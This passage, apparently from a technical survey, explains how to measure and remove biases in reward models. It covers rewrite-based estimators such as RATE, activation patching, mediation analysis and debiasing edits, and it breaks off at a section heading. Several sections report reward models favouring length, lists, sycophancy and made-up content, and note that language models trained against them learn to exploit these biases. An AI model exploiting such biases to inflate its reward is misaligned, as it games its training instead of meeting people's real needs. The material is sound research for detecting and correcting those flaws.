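One review started with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. A second review started with a consonant and had no typos. It scored −5.2 originally, −5.2 after the first rewrite and −5.1 after the second. For these two reviews, the naive estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate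 is −0.05. Over the full data, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

A second experiment treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a review is, so length should have little effect. Using roughly 9,000 film reviews at a time, Reber and colleagues raised the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered it from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect closely followed this correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

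Another experiment varied how often helpful responses were complex, using 5,148 responses and the reward model ArmoRM. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. Because the true effect is unknown, this is evidence that the double-rewrite estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate.

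These conditions favour RATE because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it rewrites the text, and a review's first letter is almost unrelated to its content. Helpfulness and length are harder to change in isolation.

### What happened to the length bias

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive and double-rewrite estimators to leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several suspected biases in another, FsfairX, including a bias toward length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have led the NCSOFT model to penalize complexity.

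The paper plots these effects as bars, in standard deviations, without giving the values. It lists individual scores for randomly chosen examples, including eight answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from an internet forum. ArmoRM scored each original answer, a rewrite to the opposite length, and a second rewrite that reversed the length change. Averaging these scores gives three estimates of the effect of length.

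| Estimator | Effect of length on ArmoRM's score, eight answers |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.002 |

Most of the scores lie between 0.08 and 0.17, so an effect of 0.019 would be considerable. The longer version scored higher than the shorter one in all eight single-rewrite comparisons, but in only five of the eight double-rewrite ones. Eight answers are too few to distinguish 0.002 from zero, but they are enough to show how much of an apparent length bias can come from the rewriting.

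*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later found a clearer preference for length. It used the double-rewrite procedure on four reward models and three LLM judges, with 100 questions for each of five attributes. The models chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. These figures measure how often the models preferred a version, whereas RATE averages the size of the difference. A model that nearly always preferred the longer version by a tiny margin would therefore look biased by win rate but almost neutral by RATE.

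The effect of length also depends on the content of the added words. In one of their examples, the short answer says that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is wordier, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a reward model could prefer it for the extra information. By contrast, when Fein and colleagues padded correct answers, several newer reward models penalized the padding.

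Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to choose between the same versions, taking the majority of three votes. This comparison is useful because a causal effect is not necessarily a bias. The reward models strongly preferred lists, but people liked them too, so the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. They disagreed in more than 50% of cases for vague answers and for answers full of jargon. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

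### Errors that do not cancel

A rewriter that makes errors in only one direction breaks the assumption of direction-independence. Suppose it adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. If length adds 0.3 to the score and bullet points add 0.4, every double-rewrite comparison gives 0.7, and a larger sample makes the auditor more confident in the wrong number. Single rewrites would be more accurate here. If the original answers have no bullet points, long originals give the correct 0.3 and short ones give 0.7, so equal numbers of each average 0.5.

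One of the published sentiment examples has an error of this kind. The original text lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o made the sentiment negative by changing this to "is unable to", which presumably also made the list false. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites is the largest among the published examples in that group, and is probably due at least partly to accuracy. Rewriting twice does not remove this error, because only the negative version is false.

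The first rewrite can also remove information that the second cannot recover. One helpful response summarizes a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and its less helpful version reads "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o had no summary to work from and replied with a request for more details. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040, so the double-rewrite estimate for this response is slightly negative.

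The same thing happens on average in the seven of eight published helpfulness examples that start from a response labelled helpful. Making these responses less helpful lowered their scores by an average of 0.038, and making them helpful again recovered none of it. RATE would therefore estimate that helpfulness has zero effect in these seven examples. That estimate reflects the rewriter's failure to restore what it removed, and doesn't show that the reward model ignores helpfulness. The sample is also tiny, and the labels are imperfect. One original labelled helpful contains only the words "Horse racing", while its "unhelpful" rewrite is a proper definition of the sport.

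A third rewrite would partially check the assumptions. The first and third rewrites have the same value of the attribute, so their average scores should be equal if the assumptions hold. A gap would show that the text gets worse or better with each rewrite. But the check cannot detect the bullet-point problem, because the first and third rewrites change the attribute in the same direction and both contain the error.

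Additivity can fail on its own. If a reward model rewards length only in text without typos, the double-rewrite estimate will be the effect of length in clean text, even when the originals are full of typos and length doesn't affect their scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that even minor transformations of the input made leading reward models much less accurate, sometimes worse than guessing. A model that sensitive could easily respond to a rewriter's habits differently depending on the rest of the answer.

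### Attributes that cannot change alone

Some attributes tend to occur together. Helpful responses, for example, are often longer. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, so part of the correlation between length and score reflects real quality. They also cite a finding that length and sycophancy exploits occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations, and that training a language model to use one exploit also made it use the other more.

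In such cases, an auditor has to decide, and state, whether the added words count as part of "helpfulness", because the scores are the same under either definition. If they do, RATE estimates the combined effect of the added words and the rest of the attribute. If they count as a side effect, the rewriter is making a different error in each direction, and the estimate is biased.

The instruction to the rewriter is part of this definition. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a more helpful response is different from asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the changes look right, which they accept is a subjective judgement. In some of their own first attempts, GPT-4o answered a question it should have rephrased. For some texts no instruction works, because the attribute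 doesn't apply. For example, after two changes of sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

A few attributes can be changed without a rewriter. Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy with fixed phrases. If the prompt says the user thinks the answer is 12, the response "The answer is 12" becomes agreement, even though its wording is unchanged. When Skywork-Llama-8B had favoured the correct answer, adding a wrong suggestion to the prompt made it favour the suggested answer 11.7% to 51.0% of the time, depending on the question set. Rewriting errors cannot explain this result, but the method works only for attributes that fit a template.

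### Finding attributes to test

With RATE, an auditor has to name the attribute first. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues also start from a list of attributes in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), but they look at individual comparisons. They alter a response along each attribute and record whether the reward model's preference between two responses flips. This can explain a particular choice, while RATE estimates an attribute's average effect on the score over many responses.

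In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that lists of broad attributes may miss the specific behaviours that a reward model responds to. They have a language model read two responses and propose behaviours that might explain the gap in score. Each proposed behaviour must pass two tests. Adding it to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score.

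Requiring both results guards against some rewriting errors. A rewriter that improves every response will make additions look effective but removals look ineffective, and one that damages every response will do the reverse. An error that occurs in only one direction can still go undetected, as the bullet points would.

Plausible explanations often fail these tests. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the behaviours that GPT-4o proposed passed both. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to prefer the kinds of explanation that had passed, which raised the rate to 38–48%. An auditor should therefore treat a plausible explanation of why one response outscored another as a hypothesis. Such hypotheses can still be valuable. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine candidate biases, and found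 that Skywork-V2-8B often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that uses a language model to improve or degrade answers along one quality at a time, such as accuracy. CROME then trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. CROME raised average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by up to 5.3%. Such training may improve a reward model, but it still takes a separate test to find out which concepts the trained model uses.

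### From a total effect to mediation

Even a perfect rewrite measures only a total effect. Suppose a reward model has an internal variable that tracks helpfulness accurately but has no influence on the score, while every hundred words adds 0.4 to the score. A rewriter makes an answer more helpful by adding two useful steps. The internal variable rises from 1 to 3, the length from 100 to 300 words, and the score by 0.8. Reversing the rewrite removes the steps and the extra words, and the score falls by 0.8.

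RATE gives an effect of 0.8, which is correct for this kind of rewrite. But the natural indirect effect through the internal helpfulness variable, $M$, is zero, because the helpful version would score the same if $M$ were still 1. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take the 0.8 as evidence that the model's representation of helpfulness drives its scores, even if the rewrites contained no errors. The same problem can arise with an ideal counterfactual as Srivastava and colleagues define it, because it changes one attribute and lets the effects spread to everything that depends on it.

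The missing quantity is $R(1,M(0))$, the score of the new text with the mediator at its old value. If the proposed mediator is a property of the text, the auditor can try to write this version. For length, it would include the two useful steps but be only 100 words long. In the example, it would score the same as the original, so length accounts for the whole 0.8 difference. The auditor should produce all three versions by rewriting, so that the rewriter's habits affect each of them, and check that the short version still contains the steps.

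To test a mediator inside the model, the auditor has to combine the rewrite with activation patching, which restores the mediator's old value while the model reads the new text. A third text is not enough, because any text that restores the old value may also change other things. If an LLM judge explains its grades, the auditor can also compare the judge's reasons with the effects of rewrites, but agreement would not establish that the reasons produced the grades.

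## Changing a concept inside the reward model

An auditor can get $R(1,M(0))$, the score of the new text with the concept at its old value, by overwriting an internal value while the reward model processes the new text. The remaining layers and the scalar head then compute a score from the altered activations.

### Four ways to alter activations

Suppose an auditor has used a probe to find a candidate direction $v$, of length 1, for a concept. The concept's value in a response is $v \cdot h$, where $h$ now stands for the activations at the layer the auditor chooses. Researchers change this value in four main ways.

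| Method | New activations | The concept's new value |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h + (m - v\cdot h)\,v$ | $m$, its value in another response |
| Ablation | $h + (m^* - v\cdot h)\,v$ | a constant $m^*$, such as the average over many responses |
| Projection | $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$ | zero |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | its own value plus $\alpha$ |

Projection is ablation with the constant set to zero. Researchers can also patch or ablate the whole output of one network component, which requires no direction but changes everything the component computes, not just one concept.

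Steering adds the same amount of a concept to every response, so the difference in wordiness between a wordy answer and a concise one stays the same. It can show that the score responds to the concept. Patching changes the concept by the amount that a real rewrite changed it, which is the amount needed to measure an indirect effect.

### Mediation analysis inside a language model

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure natural direct and indirect effects inside language models. It studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word was therefore to multiply the ratio by about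 94.

Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the text and setting one neuron, or one larger component, to the value it takes when the model processes "man" instead. They measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" and holding the component at its "nurse" value. Much of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is nonlinear. Both effects are measured from the original text, as in Pearl's definitions, so they add up exactly only when the text and the mediator do not interact. The rough match suggests the interactions were small here, but an auditor cannot assume the same for a reward model.

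The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method also works for models that classify text. A scalar reward model is even simpler, because its score can serve as the outcome.

### The four runs

The procedure runs the reward model four times for each prompt. The hypothetical scores here are for a one-line tip about a wine stain and a fuller rewrite of it.

1. Score the original and record the concept's value, $M(0)$. The score is 0.5.
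2. Score the rewrite and record the concept's value, $M(1)$. The score is 2.0.
3. Score the rewrite again with the concept set to $M(0)$. The score is 1.1.
4. Score the original again with the concept set to $M(1)$. The score is 1.2.

The natural direct effect is the third score minus the first, 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. The natural indirect effect is the second score minus the third, 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9, or 60% of the total effect of 1.5. Pearl's version of the indirect effect is the fourth score minus the first, 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, or 47% of the total. The two versions differ by the interaction, 0.2. The auditor repeats the procedure for many prompts and publishes the averages and the spread.

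Both texts should come from the same rewriter, as in the double-rewrite method, so that the changes it tends to make are not counted in the direct effect. A simple test for bugs is to patch a response with its own recorded value, which should reproduce its ordinary score. Moving the activations by the same distance in random directions shows how much the score changes under any disturbance of that size.

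Deciding where to patch is harder. The original and the rewrite usually differ in length, so their tokens don't line up. Vig and colleagues avoided this problem by changing a single word. For longer rewrites, the auditor can patch only the last token, from which the scalar head computes the score. But later layers can still pick up the concept from the other tokens, which makes the measured indirect effect too small. The auditor could instead set the concept at every token of the rewrite to its average value in the original, though this disturbs the model more.

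The layer matters too. After the last layer, the head is linear, so both versions of the indirect effect reduce to

$$(w\cdot v)\,\big(M(1)-M(0)\big).$$

In the three-entry model, for example, length has no indirect effect because its entry has a weight of zero. The auditor can compute this effect from the first two runs. The third and fourth runs provide new information only at earlier layers, where the rest of the network may amplify the concept, discard it or combine it with something else.

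### Contributions and causes in reward-lens

Nadaf used reward-lens to compare two ways of ranking the components of a reward model. The models were Skywork and ArmoRM, which have 8 billion parameters each. Each of their 32 layers consists of an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, so the score splits into

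$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b,$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the last token's representation before the first layer. The split is exact if the final normalization step, which rescales the total before it reaches the head, counts as part of $w$. For ArmoRM, Nadaf uses the average of the directions for its 19 ratings as $w$. That is an approximation, because ArmoRM weights the ratings differently for each prompt.

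Reading off these terms, which is called attribution, takes about ten seconds per pair of responses, so Nadaf could apply it to roughly 695 pairs per model. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, in both models. In Skywork, the lists of top contributors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity were almost the same, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00. A list of large contributors is therefore weak evidence of which concept produced a score.

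Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, and Nadaf did it for only one pair per quality. Each patch replaced a component's output for the preferred response with its output for the dispreferred one. If the preferred response is $T=1$, the drop in score is $R(1,M(1)) - R(1,M(0))$, an indirect effect through that component. The library can also patch in the opposite direction, which gives Pearl's version of the indirect effect. Nadaf describes the two as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and they can disagree completely when there is an interaction, as in the aspirin example.

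If contributions were a good guide to causal importance, attribution and patching would rank the 64 components similarly, with a rank correlation close to 1. These were the actual correlations.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60 reward points, but the first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31. Nadaf reports that the late MLPs had almost no patching effect, while the early components with large patching effects made unremarkable contributions.

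Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy. When a patch disrupts a late MLP, parallel paths in the network can compensate, but no later component can restore what an early layer failed to supply. The two methods also measure different effects, because attribution leaves out everything that later layers do with a component's output. We would expect some disagreement even if both measurements were perfect.

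Redundancy can't explain the result for the last layer's MLP, though, because no later layer can compensate. If 5.60 is the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses, patching it at the last token should change the score by roughly that amount, apart from the effect of normalization. The patch may have failed because of how the library handles texts of unequal length. It copies activations position by position from the start and stops where the shorter text ends. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. Only the last token affects the score in the last layer, so the patch would do nothing, however important the MLP is. Or 5.60 may be the MLP's contribution to just one response, and its contribution to the other may be similar.

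The score change of 30.31 is also hard to interpret as mediation. It is almost five times Skywork's average gap of 6.4 between the preferred and dispreferred responses in helpfulness pairs. The first layer's MLP processes representations close to the individual words, so swapping its output position by position probably gives later layers an incoherent mix of two responses.

Nadaf acknowledges that one pair per quality is only an example and may not represent other pairs. Each mean covers three pairs, too few to conclude that Skywork and ArmoRM differ. A few extreme components can also change the result. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was 0.42, but the rank correlation was 0.125. Repeating the test on a few dozen pairs, with the responses aligned at their last tokens, would show how much of the gap remains. Until then, the equations are a better reason than these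 correlations not to treat a contribution as a cause.

### Concept slopes

Nadaf also steered both models along directions for six concepts, using values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. The slope is the change in score per unit of $\alpha$. The results for Skywork were as follows.

| Concept | Cosine with $w$ | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
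| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The scores rose in almost perfectly straight lines. Nadaf takes this as a strong signal that the model represents agreement, for example, as a linear direction. But the library extracts and adds directions at the final layer by default, and there a straight line follows from the algebra. For a direction of length 1,

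$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$ and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. The slope is therefore the cosine times a constant that is the same for every concept. A direction chosen at random would give an equally straight line.

The ratios in the last column of the table fit this explanation. They differ by less than 5%, which the final normalization step or the low-precision arithmetic could explain. The slopes therefore add almost no information to the cosines, which are another measure of how the average scores of the contrasting examples differ. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a real experiment, because the result would then depend on what the later layers do.

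For ArmoRM, the same ratio varies from 0.046 to 0.102, probably because the cosines use the average of the 19 rating directions, while the score uses weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf notes that ArmoRM's response to steering is only about 1% as large as Skywork's. Much of that difference arises because the two models' scores are on different scales. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction changes Skywork's score by 0.847, or 13% of its average gap on helpfulness pairs, and ArmoRM's score by 0.0079, or 10% of its average gap.

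Small tests with edited text give another reason not to rely on the slopes. Skywork's slopes for verbosity, confidence and agreement are all positive, but it scored longer versions of the same content lower on average in three pairs. It also scored confident wording lower than hedged wording in two pairs, and flattering agreement with a false claim lower than an honest correction in two others. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but penalizes flattery. The agreement direction may also include some general quality, just as the "verbosity" direction in the three-entry model included helpfulness. Two or three pairs per concept are too few to be conclusive, but they show that a positive slope does not guarantee that expressing the concept in text will raise the score.

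### Removing a bias

Most other work that changes reward models from the inside aims to remove a bias rather than measure mediation. Fein and colleagues project out bias directions just before the head. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switches off formatting features in early layers. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the head. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* presents CIRM, which sets selected neurons to fixed values.

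| Method | What it changes | Value at which it fixes the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | a direction after the last layer | zero |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | ten features in the first ten layers | zero |
| BiasReducer (Liu and colleagues) | the head's weight on a direction | any value, because at full strength it no longer counts |
| CIRM | neurons that correlate with style | the median of each neuron |

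In each case, the concept, as the method represents it, no longer differs between the two responses, so the remaining score gap is a controlled direct effect. A partial edit leaves some of the concept's influence in the gap. Of the four studies, only CIRM aims to estimate this effect. All four mainly report how often the edited model picks the right response, and none reports an indirect effect.

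#### Projection before the head

Fein and colleagues repeated their padding test after projecting out the length direction. The table shows what percentage of the time each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
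| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

Projection removed nearly all of DeBERTa's bonus for padding and about three quarters of the penalty for padding in three of the newer models. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it removed only about a quarter of the penalty, reducing the gap between concise and padded answers from 7.5 to 5.5 points.

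Part of this success is guaranteed, because projecting out a difference-of-means direction makes the two groups' average scores equal on the examples used to find it, whatever the attribute is. Much of this correction carries over to held-out questions, but that doesn't show that the direction represented length, because the projection also removes the average effect of anything else that padding changed. The gap left in Skywork-Llama-8B may come from padding that helps on some questions and hurts on others, which an equal average would hide.

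The same method worked even better for hedging. Before projection, adding a hedging phrase to the start of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. After projection, it changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points in each model. The direction came from the same hedging phrase as the test, so a broader check was needed. On *RewardBench 2*, projection changed which response a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the ones they replaced. Mean accuracy on the benchmark was 70.1% before and after this edit, and fell to 69.3% with the length edit.

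Sycophancy was harder to remove. On one set of questions, projecting out an agreement direction reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced the rate at which the model followed a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics problems, the edit increased the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B followed a wrong suggestion from 75.6% to 88.7%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the model's activations mix agreement with useful signals, so a single direction cannot isolate the unwanted part of agreement's effect.

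#### Editing the head

Projection just before the head is equivalent to a change in the head's weights, because

$$w\cdot\big(h-(v\cdot h)\,v\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot v)\,v\big)\cdot h.$$

BiasReducer changes the weights directly. Liu and colleagues first train an encoder whose outputs track named attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, they compute a direction $C$ from the covariance between the encoder's output and the reward model's activations. The new weights are

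$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit (the published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). At $\lambda = 1$, the direction no longer affects the score. The researchers choose the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on validation data by more than a set amount. For a new data set, the method selects which attributes to edit without using any preference labels.

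Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. A single edit per data set raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. When Liu and colleagues replaced the covariance directions with the encoder's matching decoder directions, the gains fell to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points.

A covariance direction includes whatever tends to vary with the attribute in ordinary responses, so an edit labelled "length" may also work by removing other properties. The large gains are therefore good evidence that the edits remove something harmful, but weaker evidence that the harm came from the named attributes.

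An edit can improve accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs by reversing the reward model's style bias, because the incorrect response in those pairs has the better style. In Normal pairs the styles match, and in Easy pairs the correct response has the better style. The CIRM paper gives an example from an older method, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. For the reward model FsfairX, this method raised Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

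Liu and colleagues have some evidence that BiasReducer does better than that. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, against one of their reward models, with and without the edit. An LLM judge rated its answers 4.53 out of 10 for quality with the edit and 4.29 without, and the answers averaged 285 words instead of 331.

#### Switching off features

SteerRM changes activations earlier in the network. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. They used sparse autoencoders to split the reward model's activations into features and looked for features that were consistently more active for the formatted version. They then set the top ten of these features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

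In six reward models based on Llama, this raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, so the models mostly kept their ability to judge content. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank by about 30%, from 41.9 to 29.5 points. The remaining gap must come from formatting signals that the ten features miss, or from differences in style other than Markdown.

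The same features can play different roles in different models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they had found in Skywork to another reward model, Tulu, its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% and its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Tulu now did better when the incorrect response had the better formatting, so the edit had overcorrected.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, compared with 66.5–70.5% for the unedited models. This comparison does not establish their conclusion that effective debiasing requires splitting the activations into sparse features, because they used steering rather than projection, subtracting the same vector from both formatted and plain responses at each chosen layer. After the last layer, such a shift would change every score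 equally, without changing the rankings. In earlier layers, it disturbs both responses without making their formatting values equal. Fein and colleagues projected out single directions with little loss of accuracy, but only at the end of the network and for different biases.

SteerRM needs one more control because its autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly. In the layers that Sun and colleagues used, passing the activations through an autoencoder changed reward scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, even with every feature left on. To measure the effect of formatting, an auditor should therefore compare the edited model with one that uses the autoencoders but keeps all the features.

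#### Fixing neurons at their medians

CIRM comes closest to a mediation analysis. It starts with 500 comparisons from RewardBench, each between two responses to the same prompt, and five properties: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the prompt. For each property, it selects the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with that property. When the reward model compares two responses $x_1$ and $x_2$, CIRM sets these neurons to their medians, $m^*$, in both. The total effect and the controlled direct effect are

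$$r(x_1,m(x_1)) - r(x_2,m(x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad r(x_1,m^*) - r(x_2,m^*),$$

where $m(x)$ is the neurons' ordinary values for response $x$.

The edit affected at most 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in the larger FsfairX. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. On pairs where the better response was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.93% to 78.02%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.12%.

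The results were better when the researchers used the edited models to choose training data. Llama 3 had a win rate of 47.5% against GPT-4 Turbo when trained on the original GRM's choices, and 50.1% when trained on the edited GRM's choices. However, CIRM barely changed how often FsfairX chose the longer response, which was 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after, even though the neurons it held fixed had among the strongest correlations with length. Either those neurons have little effect on the score, or other parts of the network carry the same information.

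#### From a bias edit to an indirect effect

The projection and head-editing studies could have reported an indirect effect with almost no extra computation. Because the head is linear, there is no interaction, and the controlled and natural direct effects are the same. The indirect effect is therefore the score gap between two responses before the edit minus the gap after a full-strength edit. For SteerRM and CIRM, this subtraction can mislead because the layers after the edit are nonlinear, so the difference may include an interaction. Measuring the indirect effect there requires the third run, in which one response keeps its text but receives the other's concept values.

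CIRM tried this in one variant, which gave the first response the neuron values of the second. This yields the natural direct effect, and subtracting it from the total effect would have given the indirect effect. CIRM evaluated the variant by its accuracy on reward model benchmarks, where the medians did better. Benchmark accuracy is a sensible way to choose a debiasing method, but an auditor who wants to know how much of a score gap passes through the neurons needs the natural version, even if it makes the reward model less accurate.

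## When an internal intervention misleads

When patching a "length" direction inside a reward model moves the score, an auditor can conclude that length mediates the score only if the patch changed length fully and changed nothing else. The patch must also have left the model in a state that real text can produce and worked through a pathway the model normally uses.

The three-entry reward model, with its head weights of $w = (0.8, 0.4, 0)$, shows how the conclusion can be false. Take two responses that differ only in length, the third entry: a concise one with $h = (3, -1, 1.8)$ and a wordy one with $h = (3, -1, 4.8)$. Both score 2.0. The auditor uses the direction (2, 0, 3), which mixes length with helpfulness, and gives the concise response the wordy one's value along it:

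$$h' = (3,-1,1.8) + \tfrac{9}{13}\,(2,0,3) = (4.38,\,-1,\,3.88).$$

The patch raises the score from 2.0 to 3.11. It raises the helpfulness entry by 1.38, although the two responses are equally helpful, and moves the length entry only about 70% of the way from 1.8 to 4.8.

### Edits that change too much or too little

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both faults. Completeness is how fully an edit gives the target concept its intended value. Selectivity is how little the edit changes other concepts. (This is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which describes probes, not edits.)

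Measuring completeness and selectivity requires separate validation probes that predict the concepts' values before and after the edit. If the edit flips a yes-or-no concept, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the intended value. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the probe's prediction for another concept, where the shift is measured as a fraction of its largest possible value. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing therefore has low reliability despite perfect selectivity, because its completeness is low.

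Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural. The results are from the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
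|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | swaps the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | swaps the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the concept, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the concept, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP, the removal method behind amnesic probing, used the same classifiers here, so the gap between their results arises because AlterRep swaps a value and INLP removes it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does worse because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so no input corresponds to an activation with the number removed. The validation probes were not trained on such activations either, so some of the low completeness may be probe error. For a reward model,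 this favours patching in a concept's value from another response over projecting the concept to zero.

The nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method, HDMI, reached perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Any remaining unreliability therefore came from side effects.

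A selectivity score covers only the concepts someone chose to probe. Canby and colleagues checked one, but an edit to a reward model could disturb dozens. In the three-entry example, a helpfulness probe would have exposed the faulty patch, but a politeness probe might have missed it.

### Activations outside the normal range

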